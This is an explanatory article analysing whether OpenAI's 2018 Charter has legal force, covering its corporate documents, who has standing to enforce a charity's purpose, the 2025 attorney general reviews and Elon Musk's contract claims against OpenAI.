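# Is the OpenAI Charter legally binding? The Musk litigation and the attorney general reviews

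## What is the OpenAI Charter, and which OpenAI documents have legal force?

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published on its website in April 2018. It sets out how OpenAI intended to pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

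The Charter is not legally binding on its own, and no court has enforced it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move towards profit, but his case ended in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The Charter has had some legal weight since October 2025, when OpenAI accepted terms that refer to it as part of the California and Delaware attorneys general's reviews of its corporate restructuring. How much weight it has depends on what kind of document it is and how it relates to the other documents OpenAI has signed, filed or posted.

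### What OpenAI wrote in 2018

The Charter is a single web page with a short introduction and four principles. OpenAI says it came out of two years of work on strategy, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation. The page has no date or signature. It names no other party, mentions no board vote and has no amendment procedure.

Under the principle of broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. The principle of long-term safety covers researching how to make AGI safe and trying to get other developers to adopt that research. It also includes the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project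 that is close to building AGI first. The principle of technical leadership requires OpenAI to work at the cutting edge itself, because it thinks policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The last principle, cooperative orientation, covers working with other institutions and providing public goods. In 2018 that included publishing most of OpenAI's research, though OpenAI already expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

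Some of the Charter sounds like a contract. It uses "we commit" or "we are committed" five times, once each for the principles as a whole, safety research, the stop-and-assist clause, public goods and the use of influence over AGI. For technical leadership, the wording is only "we'll strive to lead".

The Charter's most legal-sounding sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty of loyalty and care, which directors owe to a corporation and its purpose. OpenAI could not create such a duty by announcing it on a website, but it began as a charity, and a charity's directors owe duties to its charitable purpose whatever they publish. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of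 humanity".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2018 that OpenAI had published the Charter so that the public would hold the organization accountable. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from a coalition of former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofit groups, quotes his remark. This kind of accountability relies on public embarrassment rather than enforcement by a court.

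### The companies behind the documents

"OpenAI" is the name of a group of legal entities, each with its own papers. The group took its present form in three steps.

In December 2015 the founders set up OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation ("the nonprofit"). The US tax authorities recognised it as a charity in November 2016. Not For Private Gain reports that donors gave it $130.5 million.

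In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, because research had become too expensive to run on donations. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to the California attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote, as an example, that the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. The subsidiary could raise money from investors, but it capped their returns, and any surplus went to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in control.

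On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC ("the PBC"), a public benefit corporation, which is a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the PBC's equity after the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These percentages measure ownership. The nonprofit's power to appoint the PBC's directors comes from a special class of shares that only it holds, so Fortune (2026) was describing equity when it wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control".

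### Five kinds of document, from strongest to weakest

The documents below are ranked by what a court can do when OpenAI departs from them and by how hard they would be for OpenAI to change. The ranking is rough, since a contract can matter more than a bylaw in a given dispute.

| Document | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | For the nonprofit, its directors. For the PBC, its board and shareholders, with the nonprofit's written approval for any change to the mission | A vote, then a filing with the state of Delaware |
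| Bylaws | For the nonprofit, its "members", who are the directors themselves | A vote or written consent |
| Contracts | The parties | Agreement between them, or whatever method the contract allows |
| Board resolutions | The board that passed them | A majority at a meeting with a quorum, or the written consent of every director |
| Published policies | OpenAI | A new version of the page |

The certificate of incorporation creates a corporation and fixes its purpose. The nonprofit's directors have no authority to act against that purpose, even unanimously. Not For Private Gain relies here on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. On the coalition's reading, an action that clearly threatens the purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers.

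Delaware law lets a company write almost any lawful rule about its management into its certificate, so OpenAI could have put the Charter there. In a second letter, in May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general to insist that the PBC's certificate give directors a primary duty to the mission and the Charter. The certificate OpenAI filed that October contains the mission but not the stop-and-assist clause. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the clause therefore does not legally bind the PBC.

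Bylaws are a corporation's internal rules. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's registry of charities, includes the 2015 certificate and the bylaws of January 2016. Under the certificate the corporation has no members, but the bylaws make the directors its members and let only them amend the bylaws. Either way, only the directors vote, and donors, employees and users have no say. The directors can also change the bylaws without the public noticing. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI's page on its structure lists eight, so the directors must have raised the limit since then.

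A contract gives rights to those who signed it, and one set of OpenAI contracts named the Charter before 2025. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed a company in the for-profit part of the group. A notice on its cover, headed "IMPORTANT", puts the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI Inc. Charter" ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI had taken this approach since 2019, when it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first.

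In the letter to California, OpenAI's lawyers cited that notice as proof that investors had been warned they might never see a profit and could not complain if they didn't. Not For Private Gain argued that the notice did more, because it changed the duties of the people running the business, and because the nonprofit managed that business under the attorneys general's oversight. Both readings seem right as far as they go. OpenAI could have cited the notice against an investor who sued over lost profits. A member of the public who wanted OpenAI to follow the Charter had signed no agreement with it, and would have had to persuade an attorney general to act. The for-profit business has since become a corporation, which is governed by a certificate of incorporation and bylaws rather than an operating agreement of this kind.

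A board resolution records a decision of the directors and binds the organisation's officers until the directors decide otherwise. For example, in the written consent of 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's board set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. A board could ordinarily withdraw such powers by passing another resolution. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes that harder by requiring the nonprofit to give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

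Published policies, including the Charter, rank last in legal force. OpenAI alone wrote the Charter and can change it without filing anything or getting another party's consent. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on when a model is safe to release, is another such document.

Policies in this group can gain legal force from outside laws or agreements. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law on AI developers. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks its own framework. No statute penalizes OpenAI for breaking the Charter, but the memorandum with California requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, after OpenAI had published a newer set of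 principles in April.

### How the Charter's wording compares with the certificate's

The purpose clause in the certificate has the most legal force, but the original 2015 version contained almost none of the Charter's content, as the Charter did not yet exist. Under Article THIRD of that version, the nonprofit exists specifically to fund work on AI technology, from research through to distribution. The article also states that the public should benefit from what the nonprofit produces, that the nonprofit will try to release its technology as open source "when applicable", and that no one is to gain privately. Article FIFTH irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to these purposes.

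That text does not mention AGI, safety, humanity as a whole or helping a rival. The certificate and the Charter also differ somewhat on openness. The founders included a qualified aim of open-sourcing in the certificate, whereas OpenAI forecast in the Charter that it would publish less.

The nonprofit amended its certificate of incorporation on 23 April 2020. Not For Private Gain quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which is nearly the same wording OpenAI had used for its mission in the Charter two years before. The amendment therefore put one sentence of the Charter into OpenAI's strongest legal document, while the Charter's four principles stayed on the website.

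OpenAI's founders did not put the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity in the certificate they filed, though they may have had it in mind. Later accounts tend to blur this. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that OpenAI was incorporated in 2015 with that mission, and OpenAI's lawyers told California that the founders had adopted it at the start. The difference matters for any argument about donations made before 2020, when the older, vaguer purpose was in force.

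The mission also appears in the nonprofit's annual tax returns. Fortune counted six changes to its wording in nine filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. A new description on a tax form does not amend the certificate. For the 2025 restructuring, the memorandum with California ties the mission to the wording in the certificate, not the tax returns.

The Charter may still help a court decide what the purpose clause means. Courts in Delaware and California read certificates much as they read contracts. *Not For Private Gain* explains that a Delaware court follows the plain meaning and considers outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, while a California court considers such evidence if the words can reasonably bear the meaning it supports. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, concludes that OpenAI's public statements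 about its mission therefore have legal significance. The Charter is a strong candidate for use as outside evidence because the 2020 clause repeats its language and a phrase like "benefits all of humanity" can be read in many ways. But a judge who consults the Charter to interpret the mission is still enforcing the mission, which is far short of ordering OpenAI to carry out one of the Charter's four principles.

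### Two meanings of "charter"

American corporate lawyers routinely call a certificate of incorporation a "charter". The OpenAI Charter is a web page, but OpenAI also has two corporate charters in the lawyers' sense, which are filings with the state of Delaware. The 2025 documents use the word in both senses, sometimes a few pages apart.

The California memorandum refers to two different documents as charters. Paragraph 4 concerns the "OpenAI Charter" and gives its web address. Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes in the "PBC Delaware charter", which is the PBC's certificate of incorporation. This requirement does not cover edits to the stop-and-assist clause, which is in the OpenAI Charter.

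OpenAI's own lawyers have also used "charter" ambiguously. In their May 2025 letter, they quoted the mission "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter", which most corporate lawyers would take to mean the certificate, but cited the web page in a footnote. OpenAI's critics use the word for both kinds of document too. In its September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain lists the publication of the OpenAI Charter as one commitment, and a few rows later describes a rule in the "PBC charter" about what directors may consider in safety decisions. That rule is in the certificate and binds the directors. An article in Tech Policy Press urged OpenAI to use "the charter of the PBC" to spell out what safe AGI means, again referring to the filed document. Capitalisation doesn't settle which document is meant, since OpenAI's lawyers capitalised the word in the ambiguous phrase. Better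 clues are a web address or the word "principles", which point to the 2018 text, and an article number or a mention of Delaware, which point to a certificate.

### How a published promise can come to bind

A promise on a website can bind the organisation that made it in five main ways. If the organisation makes the promise to a particular person who gives something in return, the two have a contract. If it accepts donations for a stated charitable purpose, it may hold the money in charitable trust and have to use it for that purpose. Its directors owe duties to the corporation and its purpose, and a court may treat a published promise as evidence of what those duties require. A regulator with the power to oppose a transaction can make the promise a condition of not opposing it, as California and Delaware did in 2025. Finally, laws against deceptive statements forbid a business from misleading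 the public about its conduct, even if nobody has a contract with it. Each of these requires a claimant with standing, which is the right to bring that particular claim to court.

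## Who can take a charity to court for abandoning its purpose?

Usually only a state attorney general can take a charity to court for abandoning its purpose. If the directors of an ordinary company betray it, its shareholders can sue, but a charity has no shareholders. It has beneficiaries, who are often so numerous and loosely defined that none of them has a legal claim, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity".

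Courts keep beneficiaries from suing mainly to protect a charity's donations. If everyone who stood to gain from its work could sue, the charity might spend that money fighting strangers who disagreed with its decisions. The California Supreme Court raised this worry about "harassing litigation" in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). In federal courts, Article III of the US Constitution also requires claimants to have suffered a concrete injury of their own. A person who fears that OpenAI will build AGI badly does not meet this requirement, because they share that fear with the general public.

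The attorney general therefore sues on behalf of all the beneficiaries, but the charity may face no challenge if the attorney general is busy, short of money or unpersuaded. The court in *Holt* recognised this problem and let a minority of a charity's trustees sue as well, since it saw no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power". Since then, most of the argument about private claimants in California has been over how far that right to sue extends.

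### The attorneys general's powers

Delaware's attorney general relies mostly on common law, which is law developed through judges' decisions. Under the old doctrine of *parens patriae*, the state acts as guardian of property given for charity. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the 1991 case on directors' duties to a charity's purpose, Attorney General Oberly of Delaware sued the people in control of a family foundation.

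Delaware's corporation statute gives the attorney general two further powers. Section 124 lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a corporation from doing business that its certificate of incorporation does not authorise, or to dissolve the corporation. Section 284 lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to revoke the certificate of a corporation that abuses its powers. Dissolving OpenAI would be a strange way to protect its mission, so the attorney general is more likely to seek an order stopping a particular transaction.

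California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act lets the state's attorney general demand records, investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its articles of incorporation "or other instrument", and sue. The act covers charities incorporated in other states if they do business or hold charitable property in California, and OpenAI does both. The nonprofit registered under the act in 2017. An "instrument" normally means a formal document such as a trust deed, so applying the word to the Charter's web page would be a stretch.

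The act also gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, while Musk had three years to bring his fraud claim.

### Which state's law applies

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal relationships, such as the duties its directors owe. They may apply another state's law to its dealings with outsiders, though the line between internal and external matters isn't always clear.

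| Question | Governing law |
|---|---|
| What purpose does the nonprofit have, and what do its directors owe it? | Delaware |
| What do the PBC's directors owe, and which shareholders can enforce it? | Delaware |
| Did a donation create a charitable trust, or did someone obtain it by fraud? | California, in Musk's case |
| May California's attorney general supervise charitable assets held there? | California |
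| Who may sue under California's statute on charitable corporations? | Disputed, though the judge in Musk's case applied California law |
| Who may bring a claim in federal court? | The US Constitution, in addition to state law |

The dispute concerns section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that the section covers only corporations organised in California, apart from a few exceptions that did not apply. It pointed out that the code deals with out-of-state corporations in a separate chapter, which does not mention section 5142, and said that no court had ever applied the section to such a corporation.

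Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, disagreed in a footnote to her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She reasoned that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, ran its main activities there and had allegedly breached its duties there. That answers the argument from the internal affairs doctrine, but the footnote does not address OpenAI's reading of the statute's definitions, and another court could rule differently on that point.

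### Donors

Traditionally, a donor has no more right than a stranger to sue a charity after giving it money. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law specialist at Cardozo Law School, told Fortune (2024) that US law gives donors little recourse against a charity. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk more favorably than either comment would suggest.

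Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in August (No. 4:24-cv-04722). The judge first ruled on his standing as a donor in March 2025, in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. She refused to halt OpenAI's conversion before trial, but she accepted for the time being that Musk could sue as a "settlor", the person who creates a trust, citing "the modern trend in that direction".

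Some commentators took the refusal to mean that Musk probably lacked standing. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the judge had found Musk's standing uncertain, and suggested that an attorney general could bring the same claim without that difficulty. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described non-lawyer, disputes this reading. The post is right about the trust claim, because the judge doubted whether Musk's donations had created a trust at all, and an attorney general relying on those donations would have faced the same doubt.

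The "modern trend" comes from the Restatements of Trusts, summaries of American trust law that judges often follow. The Second Restatement, from 1959, expressly excluded the settlor from those who could enforce a charitable trust, but the corresponding section of the Third, from 2012, expressly includes the settlor. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change and still followed *Holt*. OpenAI read that case as requiring a donor to have a "reversionary interest", or a right to get the property back, to sue. Musk had told the court that he had no such right.

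The judge rejected this argument in January 2026. She wrote that California courts treat the Third Restatement as an update of the Second, and had let donors sue even before the Third. Her main example was *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and sued after UCLA failed to fill it with a qualified person. OpenAI's lawyers said this donor had kept a right to get the gift back. The judge replied that under the agreement the money would have gone to another medical school, not to the donor.

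She seems to have the stronger argument about *L.B. Research*, but her use of the Third Restatement has weaker support. The California decisions she cited rely on it for general guidance or on other points, and OpenAI said that no California court had endorsed the new rule for settlors. She is also a federal trial judge interpreting state law, so her ruling does not bind California's courts or other federal judges.

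OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given it the money directly. Part of it went through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. The rest went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may advise the fund on which charity should receive it. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue his fund for charging excessive fees. OpenAI argued that Musk had likewise given up his legal interest when he paid the intermediaries.

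The judge distinguished the two cases. Pinkert had complained about fees, over which he had no advisory rights. Musk had used his advisory rights to direct money to OpenAI, and he was suing the charity that received it. She added that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement.

Even on her reading, a donor can enforce only the trust that the donor's own gift created. Under the Third Restatement, a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no such trust, so someone who donated to OpenAI without conditions would have no claim. Whether Musk had attached conditions was a factual question for the trial.

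### Directors, members and employees

A charity's directors and officers can sue under section 5142. So can its members, by bringing a derivative action in the corporation's name. At OpenAI the directors are the only members, so the handful of insiders who can sue would mostly be challenging decisions that they or their colleagues had made.

Former insiders are in a much weaker position. Musk left the board in February 2018. Shivon Zilis, who has worked for Musk and sued alongside him, was a member from March 2019 to March 2023. Suing on OpenAI's behalf, they accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of self-dealing. Section 5233 of the same code defines self-dealing as a transaction in which a director has a material financial interest, unless one of three exceptions applies. In March 2025, the judge held that past board membership was "insufficient as a matter of law". In May,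 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their derivative claims for breach of fiduciary duty on the same ground.

In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a charity's director who sues while in office can continue the suit after losing the seat. OpenAI cited the case to argue that past directors lack standing, which is correct for directors who left before suing. A dissenting director of a California charity who wants to sue therefore needs to file before resigning. The same should hold for OpenAI's directors if Judge Gonzalez Rogers was right to apply section 5142 to OpenAI.

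Neither statute lists ordinary employees among the people who can sue. They can send information to an attorney general or ask a court to accept an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") brief. Anyone may offer such a brief, but it gives its author no right to a remedy. A group of former OpenAI employees offered one in April 2025. The judge refused it because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode Justice, an advocacy group.

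### Relators, and what the attorneys general told the court

A private person can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the public's behalf. In California, someone who gets this permission is called a relator. The attorney general keeps control of the case and can take it over or end it.

Musk first tried to involve California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, by making him a party to the lawsuit. Section 5233 lets a private claimant sue over self-dealing only if the attorney general is also a party. Musk and his co-plaintiffs explained in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that they had asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff and had named him as a defendant because he had not yet agreed.

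Bonta asked the judge to remove him from the case. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) quotes his two grounds: the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from being sued in federal court without their consent, and that Musk had stated no claim against him. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, he did not appear to take a position on OpenAI's conduct. In May 2025 the judge denied his motion as moot because she had already dismissed the one claim that involved him.

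By then Bonta's office had also refused, in a letter of 14 April 2025, to make Musk and Zilis relators. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI on behalf* (2025), Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that their proposed action did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. She objected that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for himself, whereas a relator should generally have "no personal stake in the relief sought". Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

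OpenAI's lawyers gave the judge the letter the next day in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk's lawyers told her that the refusal was not final and that they might challenge it in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). In June the attorney general's office declined to reconsider. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) quotes Noble as writing that no statute provided for reconsideration and that she was answering "as a courtesy".

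Bonta refused mainly because he did not consider Musk a suitable representative of the public. He did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing, and he was still reviewing its plans. The refusal shows that relator status is of little use to a competitor, though a competitor may be one of the few private parties that can afford such a case.

Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, chose to file an *amicus* brief telling the judge that her office was reviewing OpenAI's planned move to a for-profit structure. The judge accepted the brief. Mealey's' *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) reports that Musk's side called the investigation welcome but late, and said that Delaware could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests. No attorney general could do that,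 because an attorney general represents the public, and Musk also wanted a remedy for what had happened to his donations.

### Shareholders of the PBC

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has belonged to a company with shareholders, who are another group of possible claimants. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the company's directors to balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit.

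Section 367 limits who can enforce that duty. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. At OpenAI's valuation after the restructuring, 2% was worth about $10 billion. Microsoft and the nonprofit could each meet that threshold, although the nonprofit has the simpler option of replacing the directors. Employees with shares would have to sue together in large numbers. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so after a listing a small investment fund or a group of wealthy individuals could afford a large enough stake to sue.

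People outside the company have no claim of this kind. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A member of the public therefore has no more right to bring such a claim against the PBC than against the nonprofit, and Delaware's public benefit corporation statute gives the attorney general no special role on humanity's behalf. The two states can influence the PBC mainly through the nonprofit's control of it and the terms OpenAI accepted in 2025.

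### What a claimant must prove against directors

A claimant with standing still has to show that the directors broke a duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its purpose, not for their own benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. To prove a breach of the duty of care in Delaware, a claimant normally has to show gross negligence, which is much more serious than an ordinary mistake.

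Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation. Unless the claimant overcomes that presumption, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Oberly* that the rule also protects people who run charities. But if a majority of the directors had a personal stake in a transaction, they usually have to prove that it was entirely fair to the corporation.

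A PBC's directors have similar protection when they balance profit against the public benefit. Under section 365, they meet their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A shareholder who sued only because they thought OpenAI had favoured profit too heavily would almost certainly lose.

The Charter could help a claimant in several ways, including in interpreting the 2020 purpose clause. Besides stating the mission, the clause promises, as quoted in OpenAI's summary judgment motion, to distribute technology for the public benefit "when applicable". That phrase doesn't specify how a judge should weigh wide distribution against safety, but the Charter covers both in more detail.

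The Charter could also be evidence of what the directors knew. Delaware courts treat consciously disregarding a known duty as disloyalty, and the business judgment rule does not protect disloyal directors. If directors approved a deal that enriched some of them and never discussed the Charter's promise to minimise conflicts of interest, a claimant could cite the promise as evidence that they knew of the problem and ignored it. A claimant would find it hard to defeat directors who had discussed the promise, recorded why they thought the deal served the mission and left the vote to disinterested colleagues.

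California's charitable fundraising law, section 17510.8 of the Business and Professions Code, requires a charity that accepts donations to use them for the "declared charitable purposes" for which it sought them. If OpenAI relied on the Charter when it asked for donations after April 2018, an attorney general could also argue that the Charter was part of those declared purposes. OpenAI maintains that donors cannot sue under this section.

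OpenAI has partly accepted the link between its public promises and its donations. Its lawyers wrote in the summary judgment motion that the only restrictions Musk's counsel had identified matched the commitments in OpenAI's certificate, "charter, and other public-facing documents". They added that all charitable donations are subject to such public commitments. They were arguing that Musk had no special rights, because every donor gives on the same terms. But an attorney general could quote the same passage to argue that OpenAI held every donation subject to the Charter.

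That argument would probably fail without other evidence. The decisions OpenAI cited in support tie a charity's assets to its articles or certificate of incorporation and its bylaws, and one of them uses "charter" to mean the filed document, as lawyers do. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers also used the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation to identify its purpose.

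## Did OpenAI's founders make a contract with Musk?

No court has found that OpenAI's founders made a contract with Musk. In May 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claim that they had made one in their emails. She let him pursue a claim that their conduct implied a contract, but he dropped it that October. A contract would have helped him establish standing, because a party to a contract can sue over it without the attorney general's permission or a seat on the board.

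### What a contract needs

Under California law, which the judge applied to these claims, two sides have a contract if they agree to the same terms, the terms are definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them, and each side gives or promises something in exchange. Lawyers call what each side gives or promises "consideration". A promise to make a gift is usually not a contract, because the giver gets nothing in return. Most contracts don't have to be in writing, but an unwritten one is harder to prove.

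A contract can be express, with its terms stated in words, or implied in fact, with the parties showing their agreement by what they do. For example, a customer may sit down in a barber's chair for a haircut without either the customer or the barber mentioning the price. An implied-in-fact contract still requires an actual agreement and exchange.

Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if the person who made it got nothing in return. The promise must be clear, and the other person must have reasonably and foreseeably relied on it and lost something as a result. A court can then order whatever fairness requires, which may be only repayment of what that person spent in relying on the promise.

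### The complaint of February 2024

Musk filed his *Complaint* (2024) in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February against Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" with two terms: OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for a company seeking to maximise profits; and it would make its technology open source, holding back only where safety concerns outweighed openness and never for commercial reasons. Musk said that in exchange he had given OpenAI more than $44 million (the federal court later put the figure at about $38 million), advised on research and recruited leading scientists.

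Musk attached no signed agreement to his complaint. He said the founders had recorded the contract's terms in the nonprofit's 2015 certificate of incorporation and in "numerous written communications", and he quoted one email exchange in the contract claim. Altman had emailed him on 24 June 2015 with a plan for an AI lab in which a foundation would own the technology and use it for the world's benefit, and Musk had replied, "Agree on all."

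Both documents are weak evidence of a contract among the three founders. By Musk's own account, Altman did not put Brockman in touch with him until November 2015, five months after that exchange, and the nonprofit did not exist until December. Brockman and the nonprofit could have joined the agreement later, but Musk would have needed to show that they did. Only Jonathan Levy, the incorporator, signed the certificate, and it contains no promise to Musk. Its aim of open-sourcing "when applicable" is also looser than the second term Musk alleged.

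Musk alleged three breaches, all connected with Microsoft. OpenAI had licensed its GPT-4 model exclusively to Microsoft, had kept the model's design secret and charged for its use, and had given Microsoft a seat on the nonprofit's board. (Microsoft's representative was in fact an observer without a vote, as Musk acknowledged elsewhere in the complaint.)

From these facts he built five claims:

- **Breach of contract**, for departing from the Founding Agreement.
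- **Promissory estoppel**, because he had given money and time in reliance on the same promises.
- **Breach of fiduciary duty**, for using his contributions for purposes other than those for which he gave them.
- **Unfair business practices**, for seeking donations under false pretences.
- **Accounting**, a request that OpenAI disclose what it had done with the donations and the technology they paid for.

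Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology public and to stop using the nonprofit's assets to enrich the individual defendants, Microsoft or anyone else. He asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. He also sought damages, which he said he would give to charity.

### What Musk made of the Charter

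Musk used the Charter mainly as evidence that the other founders had later confirmed what they had agreed to. He did not claim that it was the contract or any part of it. He dated the Founding Agreement to 2015, and OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, two months after he left the board.

According to Musk, Altman sent him a draft of the Charter that April and asked for comments. The complaint quotes the draft's commitment to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, its sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity, and its promise to minimise conflicts of interest. Musk placed these quotations under a heading alleging that Altman and Brockman had repeatedly reaffirmed the Founding Agreement. He also cited OpenAI's 2019 warning to investors that the Charter's principles came before profit.

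In a passage on corporate structure, Musk wrote that under "OpenAI's charter" the board's "sole fiduciary duty is to humanity", though the Charter's word is "primary". He did not mention the stop-and-assist clause or ask for an order enforcing the Charter.

The Charter is weak evidence of the alleged agreement. It contains no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit or release its models as open source. OpenAI did write that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, which fits the safety exception in Musk's second term, but it did not mention commercial secrecy. The Charter is consistent with a Founding Agreement, but OpenAI could equally have written it without one.

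### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI (2024) replied on 5 March with a blog post, signed by Altman, Brockman and three colleagues, that quoted from Musk's emails. The next day its lawyers told the court in OpenAI's *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) that there was "no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk". They said that the certificate and the emails contained no promises to him, and that he had not even alleged that his donations depended on OpenAI following a particular business plan.

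The emails weaken the case for the term about openness most. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

They are less decisive on nonprofit status. OpenAI says that in late 2017 Musk agreed that the next step was to create a for-profit entity, and that he wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. When the others refused, he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. In a later timeline, OpenAI added that he had created a for-profit company for the purpose. This shows that Musk was willing to give up the nonprofit structure on terms that suited him, but not that he agreed to let the others give it up without him, and people who have a contract can discuss replacing it. Still, one would expect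 someone who believed he had bought a permanent promise of nonprofit status to mention it while negotiating to end that status.

OpenAI then filed a demurrer, arguing that the complaint failed even if everything alleged in it was true. Law360's *'Make Believe' Can't Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024) reports that OpenAI called the agreement "make-believe" and the complaint too vague to answer. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before the state court had settled the matter. According to Fortune, he gave no explanation.

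### The federal case

Musk sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. Breach of contract was now one of many claims, and by November he and his co-plaintiffs were making 26. Fortune reported that OpenAI's lawyers described the new complaint as "the carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" padded with accusations of fraud and racketeering.

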